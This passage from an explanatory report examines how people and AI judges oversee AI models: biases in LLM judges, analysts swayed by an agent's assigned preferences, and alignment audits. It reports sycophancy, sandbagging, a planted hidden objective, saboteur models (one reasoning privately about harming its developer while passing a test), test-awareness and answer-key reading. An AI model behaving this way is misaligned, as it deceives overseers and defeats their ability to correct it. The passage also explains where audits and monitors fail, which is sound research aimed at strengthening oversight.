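The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. A few testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI went with the test results and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

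The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they must have seemed. The update had trained the model partly on user approval, which the tests then measured. If users like being flattered, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. The testers' unease came from something other than user approval, so it deserved more weight than a vague concern usually gets.

This case doesn't show that testers' unease is generally reliable. OpenAI wrote its account after the problem had become public and didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine. A tester who finds every new model slightly off would also have been right this time. A remark that named the fault would have been more useful, because someone could then have written a test for it.

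OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch. It also committed to acting on qualitative warnings like the testers', which had been roughly correct, even when A/B tests look good.

### Biases of AI judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model compare answers instead. These judges have their own biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured them in 18 AI judges, including reward models. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had already compared and rewrote both, adding a feature such as length or flattery to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. Other tests changed the context, for example by swapping the order of the answers. They then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts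 became wrong.

| Judge | Length | Assertiveness | Sycophancy | Attractive formatting | Overall accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 35.3% | 39.7% | 41.1% | 69% → 48% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 13.7% | 84% → 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 22.1% | 84% → 82% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (a reward model) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 22.2% | 80% → 78% |

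The middle columns give the share of correct verdicts that each feature overturned. They exaggerate the damage for the better judges, because any rewriting will change some verdicts by chance and these columns leave out changes from wrong to right. Over all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. The last column, calculated from these counts, accounts for changes in both directions. By that measure, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo fell below chance, while the better judges lost only a few points.

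Automated judges also differ in how they respond to length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Three of the models preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. When Soumik cut off the end of an answer, all five usually chose the complete version, so some preference for length can be sensible. The order of the answers made almost no difference, although earlier research had found a large effect.

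Persuasive wording can sway AI judges even in mathematics, where it should be irrelevant. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that all 14 judges tested often gave inflated scores to wrong solutions that contained persuasive language. Answers can also mislead without emotional appeals or boasts of expertise. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compares 41 ways of writing a misleading explanation for models that judge images and text, and finds that the amount of persuasive rhetoric in an explanation did not predict how much harm it did. An AI judge told to watch for salesmanship could therefore miss a false explanation that is plain and plausible. Human judges in the consultancy experiments had similar trouble when evidence was missing.

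### Warning an AI judge about its bias

Researchers can test a warning more cleanly on an AI judge than on a person, because they can give the same model the same answers with and without the warning. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with three models and seven biases in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. To test the effect of fake citations, they added invented studies and institutions to wrong answers and left the right answers plain. The warning named and described the bias. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer with standard instructions and then with the warning.

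| Misleading feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |
| Confident wording | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Length | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |

The warning helped a good deal against fake citations and somewhat against confident wording, where two of the judges had room to improve. It barely helped against length or formatting. Gemma 4 26B chose the wrong answer nearly a quarter of the time on the length test, and did no better when warned that length might mislead it.

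The gains on citations may not reflect better judgment. In that test, the wrong answer always had the citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. That judge would do badly on ordinary work, where citations are often real and relevant. To tell better judgment from a new bias against citations, the researchers would have needed pairs in which the right answer had the citations.

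*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested instructions that told judges, with increasing firmness, not to reward citations for their own sake. On pairs with equivalent content, the strictest version stopped the worse-cited answer from ever winning, mostly because judges declared ties. Commercial judges still got at least 93% of the clear-cut cases right. According to the paper, the danger of strict instructions is in closer comparisons, where both answers reach the right conclusion but one supports it more fully. A judge that calls a tie whenever citations are involved may miss that difference.

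Yin and colleagues also had each model give a verdict, criticise it for a named bias and then reconsider. For length bias, this worked better than the warning, raising Gemma 4 26B from 76.4% to 91.6%. For fake citations, it worked less well than the warning. Claude Opus 4.6 initially got 106 of the 500 citation cases wrong. Self-criticism corrected 28 of them, and the warning corrected 62. The critiques typically described the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Similarly, some viewers of the deepfake confessions accepted that a video was fake but still believed what it showed.

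Asking Claude Opus 4.6 about a specific bias sometimes helped more than asking whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict. On the length test, the general question raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.8%, while naming length raised it to 98.6%. On fake citations, the general question raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.8%, and the specific one raised it to 84.4%. But the general question worked just as well against a preference for cheerful wording or for a particular position. Yin and colleagues conclude that general self-criticism is nearly as effective as the specific kind, which overstates how well it works for length and citations.

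### How AI judges differ from human raters

AI judges and people often err in the same direction, but the size of the effect can differ greatly. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, while general-purpose models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 pairs of answers that differed in formatting. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what raters in general prefer, but the gap is large.

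An AI judge's bias is also more consistent, which makes it easier for training to exploit. Among 30 human raters, those who dislike bullet points partly offset those who love them, whereas 30 copies of one model mostly repeat the same preference. Using several models would reduce the bias on length, since some of Soumik's judges favoured long answers and one favoured short ones. It would reduce the bias on formatting less, since all five favoured formatting to some degree.

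However, developers can change an AI judge in ways they cannot change a person. Soumik had AI judges score each answer against a list of criteria, reason step by step, and repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant gain. Agreement with people is an imperfect target because a judge can increase it by copying their mistakes.

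Developers can also retrain the judge to counter these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples to a reward model's training in which the padded, flattering or vague version of an answer lost to the plainer one. After this training, reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%.

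## Analysts who followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preferences

The raters in the RLHF experiments judged finished answers that were mostly either right or wrong. People who work with an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by running code and editing files, also face choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as how to measure success. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the legwork while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, published in October 2026 as *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

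Researchers recruited practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies and treatments. Fifty of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data for the board of a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for its subsidised advisory service. The board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4% and end it otherwise, but had not defined productivity. The analysts had all passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to 新智元's Chinese-language news report *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

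Each analyst made five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the two groups directly and adjust for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The whole membership |
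| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue for its assigned option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent's preferences.

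### What the coin flips decided

On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered four estimates of the agent's influence:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | < 0.001 |
| Choosing a recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
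| Making a recommendation that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 points | < 0.001 |

The 72 points and the 86% express the same result. If nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it, the agent's randomly assigned preference determined 72 of every 100 choices, and analysts would have made the other 28 the same way whatever the agent favoured. About half of those 28 would match the agent's preference by chance, which gives 72 + 14 = 86.

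The agent influenced the analysts without lying. The researchers, whom KIberblick quotes, attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and on 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But this passivity can't explain the whole effect, because even if the assigned preference had determined all of those decisions, it must also have determined more than half of the rest.

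Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option. The 53-point effect implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them. As the agent agreed about half the time, these analysts would have ended up with its option in roughly three quarters of cases, somewhat less than the overall 86%. Taking a side first may therefore have offered a little protection. However, analysts chose whether to do so, and those who did may have had firmer views to begin with. The agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position on 77% of decisions.

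The agent's preference had less direct influence on the final recommendation. The effect was 17 points (p = 0.069), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or about half the size of the effect on the earlier decisions. By that stage, analysts could compare an estimate of the service's benefit with the board's threshold, which left less room for persuasion.

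But the agent had already influenced the estimate. Each of the earlier choices could move it by several percentage points, about as much as the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips behind those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. With at most 50 recommendations to predict, some of the difference may be luck.

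The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 analysts had started, so early results could have influenced it. This would be a reason to distrust a borderline effect, but it hardly matters for an effect of 72 points.

### What the analysts' own accounts left out

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every decision were just as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

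These figures don't show that the analysts were hiding the agent's role or were unaware of it. People who find an argument convincing usually justify their choice with that argument and don't mention where they heard it. Some of the overlap could also be coincidence, because trained statisticians already know the standard case for each method, though coincidence is a less likely explanation for near-verbatim wording. The 52% were not clearly mistaken either, because the question was about the recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest.

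The analysts' accounts are still a poor way to detect influence. A manager who read them would find respectable statistical reasons for each choice. She could not tell that another analyst had given equally respectable reasons for the opposite choice because that analyst's AI agent had been randomly assigned the opposite preference. As Turner points out, asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them.

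The Transmitter describes an experiment that found the same gap without AI. Researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgment.

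An analyst can't repeat the afternoon to find out what she would have done if the agent had argued for the other option. Researchers can instead randomly assign the agent's preferences and compare groups of analysts, but this doesn't show which of an individual analyst's choices were her own.

### Expertise, distrust and the quality of the work

None of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. This is weak evidence that these factors make no difference, because only a large difference would show up reliably among 50 people, nearly all of whom followed the agent most of the time. The people who distrusted AI most may also have been missing from the comparison, since 11 of the 61 analysts recruited chose not to use the agent.

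Expertise seems more useful when there are errors to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work closely, even though they finished less as a result. In the farming trial, an expert who checked either option closely would have found it defensible, so her skill at catching mistakes would have given her no reason to object.

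The 11 analysts who worked without the agent did worse in other respects. Six of their 11 analyses (about 55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 (6%) done with the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. The difference in flaws is too large to put down to chance, but people who turn down an AI agent may differ in skill or motivation from those who accept one. The trial randomised the agent's preferences, not access to it, so it can't show how much of the improvement the agent caused.

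### Whether the analysts should have resisted

Following an agent's advice on a choice between two defensible options can be reasonable if the agent makes fewer mistakes than a person working alone. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and the agent gave them honest arguments. Someone with no strong view on whether large farms should count for more loses little by accepting a sensible suggestion. Unlike the doctors who followed altered diagnoses, these analysts were not accepting errors, so the 86% is not a false acceptance rate.

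A board reading the report would probably mistake the analyst's choices for evidence of independent judgment. If it commissioned a second report to check the first, the two analysts might agree only because they had followed the same agent's advice. The coin flips prevented this by pushing analysts in different directions. In ordinary use, the agent's preferences would be more uniform. Without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. It might also argue for its choices less insistently than an agent told to take a side.

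People can also follow hidden preferences when doing so harms them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated the options in financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three worse ones, such as a fitness tracker that locked the buyer into a subscription. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and some of these were also instructed to use established influence tactics.

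The hidden objectives shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of people still called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Although the misaligned advisers were rated lower, anyone relying on the ratings to find them would have missed most of the harm.

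### An experiment with informed analysts

Neither trial shows whether knowing about the influence would have helped, because the participants were unaware of it. Awareness is Wilson and Brekke's first condition for correcting such an influence. Most professional analysts have presumably heard that AI models make mistakes, but knowing this does not help when both options are defensible.

An experiment on that question would keep the coin flips and vary what the analysts know. The agent would argue for an assigned side on half of the decisions and for both sides equally on the rest. One group of analysts would hear nothing about this. A second would read a general warning that agents sometimes push one reasonable option over another. A third would learn the procedure, including the coin flips, but not which decisions it applied to. A fourth would also get a case-specific cue, a notice on each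 affected decision.

The researchers could then compare how much the coin flip changed each group's choices. Informed analysts should give no weight to the fact that the agent favours an option, but they might still find its arguments persuasive, so the coin flip might affect even a perfectly rational group. To find out whether any extra resistance was useful, the experiment would need some decisions in which one option was a mistake, because analysts who had merely become stubborn would reject good advice as often as bad.

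It should also measure beliefs, perhaps by asking analysts after each choice how likely they would have been to choose differently if the agent had argued for the other option. The researchers couldn't check any single answer, but they could check the group's average against the measured effect of the coin flip. In the original trial, well-calibrated analysts would have averaged about 72% on the four analytical decisions. An average of 20% would have shown, as their written justifications can't, that they greatly underestimated the agent's influence.

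With fifty analysts per group, each making four decisions in which the agent had an assigned preference, a study could probably detect a warning that halved the effect. It could easily miss a warning that reduced the effect by a quarter, which would lower the share of choices matching the agent's preference only from 86% to 77%. We can't predict from earlier results which reduction to expect, because forewarning halved a chatbot's influence on British adults' policy views, but warnings left most of the anchoring effect in place.

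### How often people approve what agents do

Usage data suggest that people leave many decisions to agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to estimate who made each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It attributed about 70% of planning decisions to people, but 20% of decisions about execution, such as which files to change. People classified as experts also delegated more, with each prompt typically leading to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices.

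The farming trial is a reason to treat the 70% with caution. "Planning" includes choosing an approach, the kind of decision that the coin flips influenced. A classifier reading one of those transcripts might attribute the choice of statistical method to the analyst, even though she would have rejected that method if the agent had favoured the alternative.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that users approve 97% of an agent's requests to take individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan concerns what the user wants, so users may find it easier to judge than a line of code.

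Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a fault. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

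The testers knew somebody was evaluating them but not that the study was about approvals, and none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default on several plans. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

If the testers approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve requests, their d′ was about 0.8. They would then have had some ability to recognise danger, but an acceptance threshold so low that they rarely used it. The decline over a session could reflect an even lower threshold, poorer discrimination, or both. Telling these apart would require knowing how often the testers refused safe commands at each stage.

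Anthropic's non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produce, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they approve fewer of its actions one at a time. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki of Anthropic's February 2026 report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all of its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 did so in over 40%. The rate at which people interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

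Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. On that reading, they have replaced routine approval with more selective monitoring. But part of the rise in interruptions may come from the change in settings, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing a request and have to interrupt it. Growing trust may not be the only reason they turned approvals off. The report's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that manual approval was the default and that some users may have changed it because they preferred more independence. To tell whether experience makes people better monitors, we would need to know how often their interruptions stop harmful actions.

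## Auditors searching a model for a hidden objective

People who work with an AI agent mostly expect it to behave well, but a red-teamer looks for bad behaviour and may feel she has failed if she finds none. She can still trust a model too much, but she can also mistake clumsiness for malice, or ask a question that invites a confession, as Blake Lemoine did with LaMDA. Wrongly accusing a model can do more harm than a rater's rejection of one good answer, because it may delay the model's release, and if she does it often her colleagues will stop listening.

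In an alignment audit, auditors investigate whether a model has objectives or habits its developer did not want. With an ordinary model, they rarely learn whether they were right, so researchers plant an objective or habit in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it.

### Four teams and one concealed objective

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about flaws in the reward models used in RLHF. One made-up flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whatever the dish. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others as well. In effect, its objective was to write whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. The researchers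 also trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams had up to three days to look for concerning behaviour in the model and explain what caused it, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could talk to the model, study its internal workings and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not.

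All four teams had reason to be suspicious, so the three that succeeded probably did so because they had access to better evidence. The team that failed could only talk to the model, but it was the only team with that restriction, so we can't rule out that its members were less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, searching the training data, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The training data contained the documents about reward models, so a team that searched it could read about the flaws the model was exploiting, which is more direct evidence than outside auditors usually get.

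The model's output was also useful, though its descriptions of itself were less so. One technique from the study makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide information when it writes as the assistant may reveal it in another role.

The experiment did not include a model with nothing to hide. A team that saw hidden objectives everywhere would have done just as well.

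### Automated auditors with different tools

Anthropic soon began to automate such audits. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that an AI red-teaming agent found 7 of the 10 behaviours researchers had planted in test models.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had to identify each model's hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers varied what else it could do.

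| Extra tool | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier automated audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Having the model write users' messages, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |

The agent knew in every run that the model had a planted behaviour, but its success rate still ranged from 22% to 58%. Its success therefore depended heavily on what evidence it could get and how it used that evidence.

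Steering models towards honesty was the least successful tool in the table. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. An auditor who stops investigating once a model confesses could easily accuse it of the wrong thing.

Having the model write users' messages worked better than chatting with it because it gave the agent something to test. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the model invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies and found the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, without needing the model to describe itself.

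Reading summaries of earlier audits could also narrow an agent's investigation. Agents with the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as a drive for self-preservation, which the other agents hardly ever considered. The summaries led these agents to suspect the wrong things, though they were as suspicious as before.

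No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from examples and had been more strongly trained to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that nobody knows which of their models best resembles a future model with real secrets.

The scoring was also generous. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if at least one was correct, even if the other nine were wrong. It did not have the list of 14 behaviours, but if it had, it could have named ten at random and succeeded 71% of the time without examining the model. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

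### False alarms about harmless models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set out to measure false alarms as well as misses in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities in a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. They gave some of the models harmless oddities that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A second group of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

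The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. A model that improves sharply after seeing one correct answer may have been holding back, or sandbagging. The table gives the investigators' estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

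| Model | Sandbagging? | Estimate before training was allowed | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the investigators accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and cleared Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, writing that it was the only model fit to deploy. After training the models, they identified Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared Maple. But they also lowered their estimate of the chance that Oak was sandbagging, which it was, and ran out of time to train Yew.

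The investigators' Brier scores were 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, both worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% for every model. The rules of the game explain some of this overconfidence. To win, the investigators had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every harmless model, so they had nothing to gain by reporting 70%, and Taylor and colleagues think they probably exaggerated. The rules don't explain why the investigators leaned the wrong way so often. But with only five models, someone flipping a coin would get at most one right 19% of the time, so the result can't establish that auditors usually do worse than chance.

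The investigators were already too suspicious of the harmless models, so more suspicion would not have helped. They were poor at distinguishing these models from ones with a hidden objective, partly because they relied on transcripts, where harmless oddities looked like signs of a hidden objective. Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the investigators did not trust them enough. Their caution was partly justified, because the double negatives also caused false alarms in the probes.

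A later audit at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and used two others as harmless comparisons. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each model. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

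Bowman classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin flips. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. However, one harmless model, when asked to act as a monitor, had written a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman could not find further examples of clear sabotage, so he treated the report as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

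On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left this out of its overall reports on the other two models, whose average scores looked much like those of the harmless models. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Knowing that models can sabotage work would not have helped a manager who read only the overall reports.

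The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch. They had not learned to hide from auditors, and a saboteur that disables a safety monitor leaves evidence in the code. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers, as an honest but weaker model would. These differences could explain why one audit raised three false alarms in three chances and the other none in two, but the numbers are too small to estimate a false-alarm rate for auditors in general.

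Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if hidden objectives are rare. Suppose an audit flags 90% of the models that have one and 10% of those that don't. In a game where two of five models are guilty, 86% of flagged models really are guilty. If only one real model in 100 has a hidden objective, the chance that a flagged model is guilty is:

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.08

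An auditor who has learned from auditing games to treat a flag as near-proof will be badly overconfident. It may still be right to investigate every flagged model, because missing a dangerous one could be far worse than wasting a week on a harmless one.

Auditors can also agree on what a model did and disagree about whether it was a violation. Beam's developers ran automated audits that gave the model tasks along with unnecessary opportunities to weaken controls on its own behaviour, and an AI judge scored the results. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model tampered with evaluations only by reading a protected answer key after working out the answers itself, and it did not change what it submitted. An auditor could call this a false alarm when checking whether the model's test score was honest, but should not when checking whether the model respects restrictions.

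### Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test

A long record of good behaviour is less reassuring if the model detected that it was being tested. American models have shown signs of this awareness for some time, and Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports more generally that several properties that let overseers monitor models are weakening.

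One saboteur in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues shows how hard it can be to detect a hidden objective from a model's behaviour. In a test scenario, a supposed employee claimed emergency authority and ordered the saboteur to release another AI model outside the company. The saboteur stated in its private reasoning that its goal was to harm Anthropic, and that the order might be a test, in which case refusing could earn it more freedom to do damage later. It checked the employee's authorisation code, found that no such code existed and refused, as a trustworthy model would have.

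Here the model's account of itself revealed more than its actions did. But the researchers warn that reading a model's reasoning may not expose more realistic saboteurs. Bowman had also found this model sabotaging other tasks, so his verdict did not depend on what it wrote about its goals.

A simple calculation shows how much suspicion can weaken the evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad objective. If it does, it will misbehave in 20% of scenarios when it doesn't suspect a test. If it doesn't, it will never misbehave. After 20 scenarios with no misbehaviour, the chance of a bad objective falls to:

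0.1 × 0.8²⁰ / (0.1 × 0.8²⁰ + 0.9) = 0.001

Now suppose that a model with a bad objective recognises 90% of the scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of those. It will misbehave in only 2% of scenarios overall, and the same clean record leaves the chance at:

0.1 × 0.98²⁰ / (0.1 × 0.98²⁰ + 0.9) = 0.07

The auditor can learn very little in the second case from the record that nearly cleared the model in the first. In practice, she won't know how often the model suspects a test. How often it mentions a suspicion is only a rough guide, because a model might suspect a test without writing that it does, or mention the possibility and still behave as it would have otherwise. She knows which way to correct but not by how much, like the students who knew which way an arbitrary number would bias them.

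A model's suspicion that a scenario is fictional also makes its bad behaviour harder to interpret. The model may play along with the story and do something it would not do to a real person. An auditor who dismisses this as play-acting may miss a real danger, since a model can also mistake a real situation for a fictional one.

### METR's reasons for agreeing that the risk was low

An auditor who can't tell whether a model is trustworthy can still say what her conclusion depends on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

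Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported the claim by arguing that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. One limitation it listed was that the models might have recognised tests more often than the company believed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

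METR agreed with Anthropic because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that could stop applying as soon as a more capable model appeared, even if that model behaved just as well in audits. A reader who learned only that METR agreed might wrongly conclude that outside experts had found the models trustworthy. A conclusion based on limited capability needs a stated limit on which models it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic assessment that applied to future models only within a specified scope.

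The reviewers also disclosed that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The published criticism is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to suppress unwelcome findings, though the veto could in principle prevent a harsher review from being published.

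Overseers who rely on a model's limited capability don't have to trust its good behaviour, but a model could fake weakness too. The investigators in the sandbagging game could not reliably detect this. However, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer from the relevant test brought out the full abilities of every sandbagging model. Developers could therefore train a model this way before measuring its abilities, without first deciding whether it is sandbagging. The researchers had trained their models to do badly unless a trigger such as a password was present. Such models may be unusually easy to unlock, so the method may work less well on a model that sandbags without having been trained to.

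## Oversight procedures that rely less on resisting the impression

Training a model on one correct answer before measuring its abilities means the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the model is hiding them. Other procedures also make a good verdict depend less on the overseer resisting a convincing output, by changing what she sees, what feedback she gets or who decides.

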